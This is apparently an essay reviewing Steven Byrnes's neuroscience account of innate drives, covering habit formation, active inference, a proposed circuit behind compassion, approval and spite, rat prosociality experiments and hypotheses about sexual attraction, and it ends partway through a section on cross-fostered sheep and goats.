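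Researchers test whether an animal is planning or acting from habit by making a reward less attractive after training, usually by feeding the animal its fill or making it ill. An animal that is planning should then work less for the reward. In 1982, Christopher Adams found that rats no longer did this after very long training, as expected if their behavior had become a habit.

More recent results are less clear-cut. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice with extended training kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward, but licked less for it and checked for it less often. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the rats with 8 days of training took account of the devaluation. The insensitivity after 16 days looks like habit, but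 after 2 days the planning system should have controlled the rats' behavior.

Byrnes explains habits with a single system. Someone who walks to a shelf for sweets at first thinks about the sweets. After many trips, the walk has a positive valence of its own, and the person can set off without thinking of sweets. This also explains the mice's behavior, since the assessors that respond to a reward's taste would affect licking more than pressing. The account doesn't obviously explain Iguchi's result at two days, unless the rats didn't yet have a clear idea of what the lever would bring.

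Dayan and Berridge offer another possibility. With long training, the expected reward might broaden from one particular food to something like "tasty food". An animal would then keep working after one food had gone bad, even though it was still looking ahead.

Brain recordings could help separate these explanations. Researchers could let overtrained rats discover that the food now tastes disgusting, then look for activity that represents the food each time a rat considers the lever. Byrnes's account implies that the rats will press mainly when the food doesn't come to mind, and hold back when it does. If they often press while clearly representing the disgusting food, the two-system theory can readily explain it, because the planning system can correctly judge that pressing isn't worthwhile without controlling what the rat does. A vague representation of food in general would support Dayan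 and Berridge's account.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, has no separate reward signal. An animal has a model of what it will observe, and the model gives high probability to observations that suit its way of life, such as being fed and warm. The animal then acts to make these expectations come true. It chooses the plan π with the lowest expected free energy, which has two parts:

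G(π) = −E[ln p(o)] − E[information gain]

Here p(o) is the probability the model assigns in advance to an observation o, and E is the average over the plan's possible outcomes. If the model assigns 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry, a plan certain to end in food scores −ln 0.9 = 0.11 on the first part, and a plan certain to end in hunger scores −ln 0.1 = 2.30. The second part favours plans from which the animal will learn something.

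In this formula, ln p(o) plays much the same role as a reward, so the two theories will predict many of the same choices. Both can also describe the salt experiment. An active inference model would have to assign salt a higher probability when the body is short of it, even if the rat had never been in that state before. The rat couldn't have learned this from experience, so it would have to be innate, and the resulting circuit would look a lot like Byrnes's built-in rule.

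Curiosity offers a better way to distinguish the two theories. In active inference, every plan's score includes the information it is expected to yield. In Byrnes's model, an innate curiosity drive would be one circuit among many. If damage to a small area of the hypothalamus or brainstem abolished curiosity but left hunger, learning and planning intact, Byrnes could easily explain it, but it would be awkward for the standard form of active inference. The result would count against particular models built on Friston's free-energy principle without refuting the principle itself, which Friston regards as mathematical and not falsifiable by experiment.

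### Motivation without motives

Psychologists often explain behaviour by naming a motive, such as when they say a student works hard because she has a strong need for achievement. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, object that such a motive is a black box, which labels a group of behaviours without explaining how they come about. They want to explain the behaviours by the underlying mental computations instead. Their main candidate is a loop in which people notice a gap in their knowledge, find it rewarding to close the gap, and so learn to seek out more information.

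Byrnes would agree with Murayama and Jach that "need for achievement" is probably not a circuit in the brain, and he also agrees that reward shapes thinking as well as action. They disagree about where the reward comes from. Murayama and Jach put most weight on information, whereas Byrnes expects a long list of specific drives, some of them social.

Their article appeared with more than twenty commentaries. Some psychologists replied that many theories of motivation already describe mechanisms. Researchers who study achievement motivation argued that computations alone don't explain why people differ, or why the same person works hard in one situation and not in another.

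George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies self-control, accepted the role of reward but doubted that information gaps were enough. He thinks people can reward themselves more or less at will, but would soon use up their appetite if they did it constantly. So they tie the reward to events that are rare and outside their control. A solitaire player could declare victory at any time, but waits for the cards because cheating makes winning worthless. Ainslie doubts that inborn patterns supply all such rewards, which contradicts Byrnes's claim that every want begins with an innate drive.

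The desire to be liked would be a good test of the information-based account. If it is a desire for information, it should weaken once a person is quite sure what others think of them. If it comes from its own innate circuit, praise from an old friend should still feel good even when it contains no new information. Researchers should also eventually find cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem that are specific to it, so that silencing them would remove the desire to be liked without affecting curiosity.

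## Compassion, approval and spite

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the wish to be liked comes from the same circuit as compassion and spite. He used to think it had its own circuit. If his current proposal is right, silencing the shared circuit would remove all three.

Byrnes's main example is Zoe, a boss who loves to exercise arbitrary power, so conversations with her are often stressful. Suppose Zoe walks up to your desk looking tense. For you to care about her tension, your brain has to solve the symbol grounding problem for somebody else's feelings.

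### Reading Zoe's feelings

The process starts with built-in detectors for conspecifics (members of the same species). They respond to cues such as faces, voices, touch and the way people walk, and newborns' interest in face-like patterns suggests that at least one detector works from birth. Byrnes thinks they all trigger a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A short-term predictor learns to trigger it too, so the flag can also turn on when you think about someone who isn't there.

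He is confident about the detectors, because nearly all animals treat their own kind differently from everything else. He is much less sure where the flag is, but his best guess is one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, many of which have social functions. He suggests looking for it by first locating the face detector, then tracing its connections and testing each target.

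Normally, the cortex's concepts of feelings have to fit the signals arriving from your own body. According to Byrnes, the flag briefly cuts attention to those signals. The detectors have also triggered an orienting reflex, so the rest of the cortex is focused on Zoe. The feeling concepts then change to fit her instead. If you associate her clenched jaw with stress, your concept of stress becomes active, even if you are relaxed.

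Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, though he thinks the phrase may be too grand. It requires only a learned association between Zoe and a feeling, active for a fraction of a second. You don't have to take her perspective or feel her stress yourself. He doesn't expect people to notice the gap in attention to their own bodies, since such brief gaps are common and hard to detect.

The Steering Subsystem still can't read the concept of stress, so a predictor has to translate it. Byrnes supposes that the brain has at least two predictors of bodily arousal, which learn from different information:

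| | Learns from | Learns when you attend to | Output when Zoe appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor of your own reaction | What you see | The outside world | High if talking to Zoe tends to stress you |
| Predictor that reads feelings | Your feeling concepts | Your own body | High if Zoe seems stressed |

The second predictor learns only that the feeling of being aroused goes with being aroused, but this is enough to turn an unlabelled concept into a signal that built-in circuits can use. Because the predictor has learned only from your own body, it responds to the concept of stress in the same way whoever is stressed. It has to stop learning while you are thinking of Zoe. Otherwise, because her stress often isn't followed by arousal in you, the predictor would gradually stop responding to it.

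This mechanism only works for feelings. You can work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but the Steering Subsystem has no signal for saxophones, as it does for pain, arousal and goosebumps. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can't react directly to what other people see or think, only to how they seem to feel.

### From her feelings to a reward

Another predictor detects pleasure and displeasure in the same way. When it responds while the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem receives a signal that someone else seems to be feeling good or bad. Two other quantities determine how rewarding this is.

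The friend-or-enemy setting is positive for people who feel like they're on your side and negative for people you hate. At the negative extreme, it means you should attack them right now. Phasic arousal is the jump in your bodily arousal when you notice someone, and it tracks how much is at stake. You might feel equally warm towards your neighbour and your boss, but react much more strongly to your boss's mood.

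As a simplification, the reward is the product of three numbers:

R = A × F × P

- A is your phasic arousal, from 0 to 1.
- F is the friend-or-enemy setting, from −1 (enemy) to 1 (friend).
- P is the pleasure the other person seems to feel, from −1 (misery) to 1 (delight).

Suppose a friend has just lost her job, with A = 0.5, F = 0.8 and P = −0.9. The reward is 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.9) = −0.36, so her misery is unpleasant for you. If you cheer her up until P reaches 0.5, the reward rises to 0.2. If the person is an enemy instead, with F = −0.8 and the same A and P, his misery gives you a reward of 0.36, and cheering him up to P = 0.5 would lower it to −0.2.

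This formula isn't from Byrnes, who draws circuit diagrams, and it leaves out several of his ideas. For instance, he thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself. He also suspects that "friend" and "enemy" are two groups of cells that inhibit each other, like the hypothalamic cells for hunger and fullness. Switching from friend to enemy could then change much more than the sign of the reward. Fullness cells, for example, inhibit hunger cells but also raise an animal's sex drive.

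The least developed part is how the brain sets F. Byrnes suggests that people who bring you good things, such as food when you're hungry, drift towards "friend". He expects many other influences but is unsure of the details, and he says the cells are, as far as he knows, "not yet known to science".

He feels pretty good about his explanation of how the brain reads other people's feelings, but calls his account of the specific social instincts he then builds on it "much more new and speculative" and oversimplified at best. He has since turned the post into a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, and released its third version in May 2026.

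### How the circuit makes people want to be liked

The circuit described so far explains why you might want Zoe to be happy. Wanting her to like you is more specific, because it depends on how she feels about you. In Byrnes's account, the detectors respond most strongly when Zoe turns to face you, makes eye contact or says "hey". She is nearly always thinking about you at those moments, so the feelings the circuit picks up are mostly her feelings about you. Over time, you learn to want her to be pleased when she thinks of you.

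Detectors for being looked at would have been useful long before anyone cared about admiration. For example, a hiding mouse should start running if a fox turns towards it.

A reader asked how the brainstem, which doesn't understand words, could know that Zoe was talking to you. Byrnes replied that it doesn't need to know, because people have built-in reactions to certain sounds and movements, and Zoe has learned how to trigger them. If you ignore her first "hey", she might say it louder or higher, wave, or poke you. Your name gets your attention because one of your predictors has learned to respond to it.

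This answer covers people who are trying to get your attention, but not praise that you overhear or read in an email. For those cases, Byrnes relies on learned predictors to extend the reaction. *Social drives 1* (2025) gives the example of someone important who said something confusing to you an hour ago. If you now realise that it was a compliment, you get the reward from the thought alone.

Byrnes used to think that the more you like someone, the more you want them to like you. He now thinks it depends on how high the stakes feel. His nine-year-old craved his parents' laughter and admiration but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to an older post, *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, warning that very little of it was still worth reading.

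The two theories often make the same predictions, because the opinion of someone you admire also feels important. A boss you like only mildly is a better test. Byrnes thinks he would still react strongly to that boss's approval, which fits the newer theory, though this is only his impression of himself.

In Byrnes's experience, compassion and the wish to be liked vary somewhat independently from person to person, even though he attributes both to one circuit. He explains this by differences in what triggers the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a distant voice but reliably reacts to eye contact will get most of her social rewards when other people are thinking about her, so she will end up caring more about admiration than about other people's happiness.

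### Four kinds of social reward

Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds, according to whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about you:

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight with them |

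These are names for clusters of situations in which one circuit produces rewards, so nobody should expect to find four separate groups of cells.

In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes attributes much everyday behaviour to Approval Reward, which makes people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those whose opinions matter to them. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, because seventeen-year-olds seem important. People can also get a weaker form of this reward by imagining how they look to someone they admire. Byrnes says he wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He thinks pride comes from this habit.

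A reader accepted that Approval Reward could make people follow norms but doubted that it could make them punish norm-breakers. Punishing a liar shows your friends that you value honesty only if they already know that people punish what they dislike, so something else must have started the practice.

Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to pick one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see her as more of an enemy and gets angry. After watching many such quarrels, everyone learns that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. Carol, who admires Doris, can then use this pattern to win Doris's approval. If Doris likes baggy jeans, Carol can mock someone who wears another kind. The reader found this plausible, as long as Byrnes could explain how the friend-or-enemy setting changes.

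Psychologists distinguish prestige, the status people get from being admired, from dominance, the status they get from being feared. Approval Reward would explain why people seek prestige. To explain why they seek dominance, Byrnes proposes a separate "drive to feel feared", with a circuit that responds when the other person seems frightened or submissive. Such a drive would be useful because an animal whose rivals submit gets food and mates without having to fight.

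Byrnes noticed a problem with his design. If a bully threatens you and your friend, and your friend submits, the circuit might reward you for it. He suggests that the circuit could switch off when you are afraid yourself. That would solve the problem, but there is no independent evidence that it does switch off.

### How people stop feeling for others

Sympathy Reward can make people ignore suffering as well as relieve it. If a friend's pain is unpleasant for you, you can feel better by helping or by not noticing. Byrnes lists five ways to avoid the unpleasantness:

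- You can think about something else.
- You can pay attention to the person without seeing them as a person, for instance by looking at their deformities instead of their face. The conspecific flag then stays down.
- You can see them as an enemy, which makes F negative.
- You can see them as unimportant, which makes A small.
- You can persuade yourself that they are doing fine, which raises P.

This is how he explains dehumanization, which on his account doesn't have to start with hatred. One example is the indifference of many people to the suffering of slaves. A slave owner who found that suffering unpleasant could have freed the slaves at great cost to himself, but it would have been easier to decide that they were content, or not fully human.

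Stronger sympathy can even make looking away more tempting. Byrnes compares this to litter in a park. You might pick up a single piece, but if a dumpster's worth is spread over the grass, you will probably go to another part of the park.

Byrnes thinks people pay attention to a suffering friend partly because compassion looks admirable, so Approval Reward encourages it. Anxiety can also force unpleasant thoughts on people, and love gives them another reason to stay with the friend.

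A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* added in the comments that people can't easily unlearn the knowledge behind a painful thought. Suppose a computer security expert realises, only because of professional training, that someone is about to get hurt. Forgetting the training would prevent the pain, but the expert needs the training to earn a living. The expert therefore keeps the knowledge, but could still avoid thinking about the victim.

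Sympathy can also extend too far. Byrnes's examples are a child worrying about a teddy bear and Blake Lemoine trying to help LaMDA, a Google chatbot. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he says that some people treat bees as automatons until they read a blog post or their friends start to care about bees. He thinks people constantly decide whom to empathise with, mostly without realising it, based partly on which option feels better.

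### Rats that free and feed other rats

Some of the best evidence about helping comes from rats. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues placed a free rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a clear tube, whose door only the free rat could open. Each session lasted an hour, and if the free rat hadn't opened the door within 40 minutes, the experimenter opened it halfway. They repeated this for 12 days and counted how many free rats learned to open the door.

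All the free rats were white males of one strain. The trapped rats, also male, were either from that strain or from a strain with black-and-white fur.

| Free rat's experience | Trapped rat | Rats that learned to open |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with its own strain | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with its own strain | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with its own strain | Black-and-white stranger | 4 of 16 |
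| Lived with a black-and-white rat for two weeks | That same rat | 5 of 7 |
| Had earlier lived with a black-and-white rat for two weeks | Black-and-white stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Raised from birth with black-and-white rats | Black-and-white stranger | 5 of 8 |
| Raised from birth with black-and-white rats | White stranger | 1 of 8 |

The groups were small, but rats helped strangers from a strain they had lived with and mostly ignored other strangers, even those of their own strain. The one fostered rat that freed a white stranger was also the only one in its group that had been around other white pups after its eyes opened.

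This fits a friend-or-enemy setting that rats learn from one individual and extend to others like it. Trapped rats gave about the same number of alarm calls whether or not their strain was familiar, so a simple desire to stop the unpleasant calls can't explain the difference.

However, the free rat might just want company. After the door opened, both rats stayed in the arena for the rest of the hour, and a rat may prefer companions of a kind it knows. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) found that rats opened the door more often and faster for a cagemate than for an empty tube. So rats don't open doors purely for fun, but they could still do it for company. In *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021) gave rats repeated choices between sugar pellets and 30 seconds with a familiar rat. The rats worked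 for both, which suggests that company is a reward in itself.

Cristina Márquez and her colleagues avoided this problem by letting rats feed a partner without freeing it. In *Prosocial Choice in Rats Depends on Food-Seeking Behavior Displayed by Recipients* (2015), they put two rats in neighbouring mazes, with one rat controlling the doors in both. This rat got the same food reward on either side of its maze, but going to one side also gave its partner food.

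According to *Lending a hand, or a paw* (2015), the rats chose to feed their partners about 70% of the time, and only one of the 15 consistently made selfish choices. But they developed this preference only if the partner reached towards the door that would get it fed. The researchers also trained some partners to favour one side even though they got food on both. The choosing rats ignored their partners' preference, so they weren't just following them.

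Byrnes says his circuit isn't needed to explain these experiments. Rats might, for instance, make a particular squeak when they're happy and find it rewarding to hear another rat make it. This would explain why they fed their partners, and why they had no preference between sides when the partner got food on both. It doesn't explain as easily why the partner had to reach for the door, since a fed rat should squeak whether or not it reached first. Perhaps reaching drew attention to the partner, or excited partners squeaked more.

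Márquez and colleagues found that the two rats investigated each other more on selfish trials, which may have given the choosing rat another reason to pick the generous side.

Hernandez-Lallement, van Wingerden and colleagues (2015), in *Rats prefer mutual rewards in a prosocial choice task*, used a similar maze and sometimes replaced the partner with a toy. With a real partner, rats chose the option that fed both animals more often than chance. But as *Exploring rodent prosociality* explains, that option also let the rat eat next to another rat, with only a perforated wall between them, so a preference for company could again explain the choice.

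These experiments test only the friendly half of the circuit. Byrnes couldn't find any evidence on whether rats make plans to hurt rats they hate. Rats do threaten and attack each other, but they could do that by reflex.

### Shared pain

Byrnes guesses that the predictor which reads feelings is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, near the brain's midline. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, found neurons there that behave somewhat as he would expect. They responded both when a laser caused the rat pain and when the rat watched another get foot shocks. Most didn't respond to a sound the rat had learned to fear, so they weren't simply signalling that something bad was happening.

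The researchers also trained a computer program to estimate, from the observer's neural activity, how strong another rat's shocks were. The same program could estimate the strength of the observer's own pain. When the researchers deactivated the region, rats froze less when another rat was shocked but just as much at the frightening sound.

So the region uses a similar code for a rat's own pain and another's, and the rat's reaction to the other's pain depends on it. This supports Byrnes's idea that the brain reads other animals' feelings with the same machinery it uses for its own. But it doesn't show that a conspecific flag cuts off signals from the observer's body, or that learning stops while this happens. To test that, researchers would have to record the body signals reaching the cortex in the fraction of a second after one rat notices another.

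The observers seem to share a feeling rather than just copy what they see. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* points out that rats don't copy a shocked rat's jumps or freeze at exactly the same moments as it does. Byrnes's circuit should work for pleasure as well as pain, but *Tickle contagion in the rat somatosensory cortex* notes that research on empathy in rodents has mainly covered negative emotions.

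There is some evidence that the reaction can change sign in humans. In 2006, Tania Singer and colleagues had volunteers play a money game with a fair and an unfair partner, then watch both get painful shocks. In men, pain-related brain areas responded less to the unfair partner's pain, and reward-related areas responded more, especially in those who wanted revenge. Women didn't show the same increase in reward areas. A friend-or-enemy setting would produce the result seen in men, but a brain scan can't show whether the sign changes in the hypothalamus.

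Research on the hypothalamus has mostly been about social drives other than compassion. Byrnes cites Liu and colleagues (2025) to support his view that loneliness has its own circuit, separate from the one for compassion. The experiments with isolated mice from Catherine Dulac's laboratory make it more plausible that the hypothalamus can contain a circuit for a social need, but they concern the need for company rather than compassion.

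### Autism and sociopathy

Byrnes uses the circuit to explain why many autistic people seem to have a weak wish to be liked but fairly typical compassion and spite. He thinks their arousal system is too easily triggered. They react to distant voices and to people at the edge of their vision, who are usually thinking about something else. They find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, so they get fewer rewards from people who are thinking about them.

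Many autistic people do dislike eye contact. In 2011, Keise Izuma and colleagues also found that autistic adults gave about the same amount to charity whether or not someone was watching, while non-autistic adults gave more when watched. This fits a weaker concern for reputation, although the groups were small. A reader of *Social drives 2* pointed to research, including a meta-analysis, in which autistic people showed above-average distress at other people's distress. That supports the idea of a reactive arousal system.

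Some evidence also goes against the account. Many autistic people work hard to hide their autism so that others accept them, which seems odd if they don't much care about being liked. The same reader was autistic and had the opposite of the pattern Byrnes describes, with a very strong wish to be liked and almost no concern for people in distress.

Byrnes suggested that the reader might feel guilt without noticing it, or might have learned long ago to shut out sympathy because it hurt too much. One person's experience can't refute a claim about what is common among autistic people. But if strong sympathy can look like no sympathy, the account can fit almost any combination of traits. It would help to measure both drives, along with arousal, in the same group of autistic people.

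Byrnes explains sociopathy more simply, as a result of very low arousal. If someone's arousal is very low, A is close to zero and all four social rewards are weak, while hunger and other drives that don't depend on arousal are normal. Byrnes thinks such people readily ask for pity because, with hardly any Approval Reward, they mind looking pitiful much less than most people do.

### Envy, rivals and private guilt

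In the comments on *Social drives 1*, a reader listed feelings that don't fit neatly into the table of four rewards, including envy. If a friend wins an award, you should be pleased, but you may feel envious instead.

Byrnes no longer thinks envy is a social instinct. If Sally has a juice box and you don't, watching her drink makes you think of the juice you can't have. You would feel much the same if you opened your lunch bag during a juice shortage and found none. But because Sally is causing the unpleasant feeling, you might start to see her as an enemy.

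The reader had quoted Tesser and colleagues, who wrote in 1988 that people feel more threatened when the person who outperforms them at something important is close to them. Simple craving doesn't obviously explain why closeness matters. A friend's award might be harder to ignore than a stranger's, but that explanation needs its own evidence.

People can also admire a rival or feel compassion for a wounded enemy. Byrnes thinks the friend-or-enemy setting can flip within a second or two, depending on what you're thinking about. Someone reading a sentence about Genghis Khan's massacres and his talent as a leader might see him as an enemy in the first half and a friend in the second.

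The reader also asked about guilt over something nobody will ever discover. Byrnes replied that being sure you won't get caught doesn't immediately remove the feeling that you might. In the same way, you can feel anxious sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, even if you know the spider can't get out.

The reader also asked why compassion doesn't grow with the number of victims, while stage fright seems to grow with the size of the audience. Byrnes answered that a news report about a distant earthquake is several steps removed from the built-in detectors, whereas someone on a stage can make eye contact with one person after another.

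Each of these replies is reasonable on its own, but the reader said Byrnes seemed to be adding new parts to the model as he went. The reader proposed measuring activity in people's brow and cheek muscles while prompts drew their attention alternately to the good and bad sides of the same person. If the setting flips, the muscles should show one reaction and then the other, with little overlap.

Byrnes doubted that such experiments were worth doing. Whichever way one came out, he said, "it seems very easy to explain the result". This is a serious weakness, because a theory that can explain either outcome gains little support from the one that occurs. He also admitted that many of his replies were early, low-confidence ideas. He puts more hope in studying the cell groups of the hypothalamus directly, and in a complete map of the connections in a mouse's brain.

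### Rival explanations

The best-known rival account of empathy relies on mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal does or feels something and when it observes another doing or feeling the same. *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy* describes the view that people share emotions because the brain maps other people's feelings onto the observer's neural circuits. Carrillo's results fit this view as well as they fit Byrnes's model. But mirroring alone doesn't explain why anyone would enjoy an enemy's pain, or how the brain distinguishes another person's feelings from its own. Byrnes adds the friend-or-enemy setting and the conspecific flag to address these two problems.

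A closer match is the "interoceptive simulation" hypothesis in *Oxytocin modulation of the insular cortex*, a 2026 review. Under this hypothesis, the brain converts signs of another's distress into a simulated bodily state in the insula, a part of the cortex that represents the condition of the body. The insula then passes this state to areas including the cingulate cortex, striatum and amygdala. Experiments confirming that the brain uses its own body maps to represent other people's feelings would support both accounts.

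*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and so have helped spread norms. Byrnes could accept this, because his circuit is meant to explain why approval is rewarding in the first place.

Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a more direct competing explanation, in which people have a psychological system dedicated to learning norms, obeying them and punishing people who break them. Such a system would explain punishment without the story of Alice and Beth. But norms about baggy jeans are learned concepts, so an innate norm system would need its own solution to the symbol grounding problem.

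The simplest alternative is that people learn to want approval because it brings other rewards. Babies get food and warmth from adults who smile at them, and adults get jobs and help from people who like them. Byrnes argues that a learned desire disappears if it stops predicting reward. This is a weak objection here, because for most people approval never stops being useful.

Seeing someone smile could also be a built-in reward, the human equivalent of an animal's happy squeak. A person with that reward would learn to please people, and might not need any circuit for reading their feelings. That person would probably enjoy an enemy's smile too, unless the reward also depended on whether they saw the other person as a friend or an enemy.

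If a friend smiles bravely when you know she is miserable, the simple rule predicts that her smile will feel good to you, while Byrnes's model predicts that it will hurt, because the circuit responds to how you think she feels. Most people would probably find the smile painful, which favours Byrnes, but the simple rule could also explain this if they have learned that brave smiles are often followed by tears.

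## Sexual attraction

Sexual attraction is harder for a theory of innate drives to explain than the pleasure of sexual touch. Nerves in the skin carry signals of sexual touch to the spinal cord and brainstem, so genes can build a circuit that makes such touch rewarding, as they can for the taste of sugar. But people also feel attracted to someone across a room, to a photograph or to a character in a novel, and no sense organ detects attractiveness the way taste buds detect salt.

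Learning from touch could explain part of this. Quintana, Mac Cionnaith and Pfaus (2022), in *Behavioral, Neural, and Molecular Mechanisms of Conditioned Mate Preference*, describe an experiment on female rats that had never mated. Researchers stimulated each rat's clitoris near an almond-scented pad, but not near an unscented one. When the rats later met two males, they more often solicited the one that smelled of almond, because the touch had made that smell attractive.

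Learning from touch can't fully explain sexual desire in humans, because people usually want sex before they have had any. Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist and AI researcher who helped develop the Reward Bases model, makes this point in *Human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment* (2022). So some built-in signal probably works at a distance.

Byrnes suggests three hypotheses about what triggers sexual attraction in *Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers (3 hypotheses)* (2025), which he says he wrote quickly and without studying the literature thoroughly. He starts from the stereotype that men respond mainly to looks and women mainly to status. He calls it grossly oversimplified but thinks it is partly true on average, with a lot of overlap between the sexes. He mainly wants to explain how either kind of attraction could work at all, since both sexes can feel both.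 His examples are heterosexual because he knows that case best, and he warns that he has no first-hand knowledge of how women experience attraction.

### Crude detectors for bodies

The first hypothesis is that the brainstem has built-in detectors for attractive bodies, like its detectors for snakes and spiders. The superior colliculus could respond to certain shapes and movements, and other structures to voices or smells. When a detector fires, it activates the attraction circuit directly. The same signal could then train predictors, so that a person's name or handwriting later has some of the same effect.

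Some animals rely on very crude cues. In 1965, Martin Schein and Edgar Hale described male turkeys that courted a model of a hen. The researchers removed parts of the model one by one until only a head on a stick remained, and the males still courted it.

If humans have detectors like this, drawings and mannequins should trigger them even when the viewer knows that nobody is there. Both can cause attraction in this way, but learning could also explain that. A better test would be to silence the superior colliculus in an animal that had never seen a potential mate. If the animal still responded normally to the sight of one, the hypothesis would be wrong for that species, or at least for that part of the brain.

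In 2010, Johan Karremans and colleagues asked men who had been blind from birth to feel mannequins with different waist-to-hip ratios. They preferred the narrower waist, though less strongly than sighted men did. A visual detector can't have caused this preference. The men might have picked it up from what other people say about women's bodies, or it might come from a mechanism that responds to body shape through any sense.

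### Simulating someone else's body

Byrnes's second hypothesis extends transient empathetic simulation from feelings to the sense of touch. When you notice another person, your learned concepts for the size and shape of a body briefly apply to that person instead of you. A predictor trained on signals from your own skin and muscles can then send information about the other person's build to the Steering Subsystem. Built-in circuits could use this information to estimate age and fertility.

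The trigger here is any thought of someone's body, so the hypothesis predicts that a written description can work as well as a picture. It also predicts that the response depends on the body you think the person has, even if a loose coat hides it.

Byrnes admits that he is "still a bit hazy on the details", and it seems to be a serious problem that the predictor learns only from a person's own body. It could learn what long legs or broad shoulders feel like, but a straight man may well be attracted to features he lacks, such as breasts, and the predictor would have no way to learn what those feel like.

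People with rare mutations in the gene PIEZO2 could provide a test, because they have almost no sense of where their limbs are and only part of the normal sense of touch. If they are attracted to the same kinds of bodies as everyone else, it would be hard to believe that the attraction depends on a predictor trained by those senses.

### Status and phasic arousal

The third hypothesis takes up most of Byrnes's post and mainly concerns women. Everyone agrees that sexual attraction causes arousal, and Byrnes proposes that arousal can also cause attraction. In his account, this can happen when phasic arousal, the same quick jolt that makes a boss's opinion matter more than a neighbour's, coincides with noticing or thinking about a particular person.

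Byrnes thinks one innate trigger for the jolt is seeing someone tall. Many animals size each other up, and a tall person is worth noticing because he could beat up you or your enemies. This would explain why women tend to prefer taller men. Most straight men would get the same jolt from a tall man, but it would make them deferential instead of attracted. Byrnes admits he has no direct evidence that height works through arousal.

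The other triggers are learned. A woman who knows that a man is rich, famous or powerful may feel that he could change her life, and her arousal predictors respond to that feeling. If the rest of Byrnes's account of social instincts is right, this reflex would need only about one extra connection between groups of cells in the hypothalamus. It would therefore be easy to evolve, but the hypothesis depends on that account, which is mostly untested.

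Byrnes thinks the circuit for sexual attraction requires a woman to see a man as a friend and not an enemy, in addition to being physiologically aroused by him. A man who threatens her will cause that arousal, but she won't find him attractive.

He lists several everyday observations that would fit:

- A woman may feel safe with a kind man but not attracted to him, because nothing seems to be at stake.
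- Her desire for a partner may fade over the years as she gets used to him, even if he is the president.
- She may discover that she likes a man only once he flirts with her, because his interest is itself arousing.
- She may be attracted to men who make her laugh, since in Byrnes's view laughter comes from arousal combined with safety.

All of these have other possible explanations, and some may not be true of most women. A more useful prediction of the hypothesis is that arousal should increase attraction only if it rises and falls with thoughts of the person. For example, a woman who is excited about starting a new job shouldn't find everyone she meets more attractive that day.

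On Byrnes's account, a roller coaster ride should draw attention to itself and away from any person. Some experiments suggest otherwise. In 2003, Cindy Meston and Penny Frohlich asked people at amusement parks to rate a photograph of someone of the opposite sex. Those who had just been on a roller coaster gave higher ratings than those waiting to get on, though not if they were riding with a romantic partner. Byrnes puts little weight on this result because the effect was small, one of the p-values was 0.049, and the researchers seem to have run many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

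Experiments have also tested men, in whom Byrnes expects this route to be weak. In 1981, Gregory White and colleagues had men run on the spot and then watch a video of a woman made up to look either attractive or unattractive. Running made the men like the attractive woman more and the unattractive one less. Arousal seems to have amplified a reaction that already existed, much as it does in Byrnes's account of compassion. The result doesn't support the idea that arousal can start an attraction by itself.

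The sex difference is also less certain than the stereotype suggests. In 1989, David Buss reported a survey of about 10,000 people in 37 samples from around the world. In nearly every sample, women said they cared more than men did about a partner's financial prospects, while men said they cared more about looks. But what people say they want may not be what attracts them. In 2014, Paul Eastwick and colleagues combined many studies in which people judged someone they had met. In both sexes, romantic interest had a correlation of about 0.4 with looks and about 0.1 with earning prospects. Byrnes could reply that a good salary doesn't excite anyone at a speed-dating event. Still, these results are a reason for caution about a mechanism he designed to explain a sex difference.

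A reader of his post also doubted the difference, and said the sexiest thing they had ever seen was a woman winning a college quiz championship by answering every question herself.

The clearest refutation would be to find that attraction to imposing men comes before the jolt, or that a drug that blunts the jolt doesn't change the attraction. Byrnes would prefer to record from the relevant cell groups in the hypothalamus, but nobody can do this in humans yet. He thinks brain scans are of little use here because the cell groups are too small and too close together.

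### Lambs raised by goats

All three hypotheses allow for learning, and animal experiments show how much learning can change sexual attraction. In 1998, Keith Kendrick and colleagues published a study of sheep and goats raised by mothers of the other species. According to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* (1998), goats fostered 21 newborn lambs and sheep fostered 18 newborn kids.

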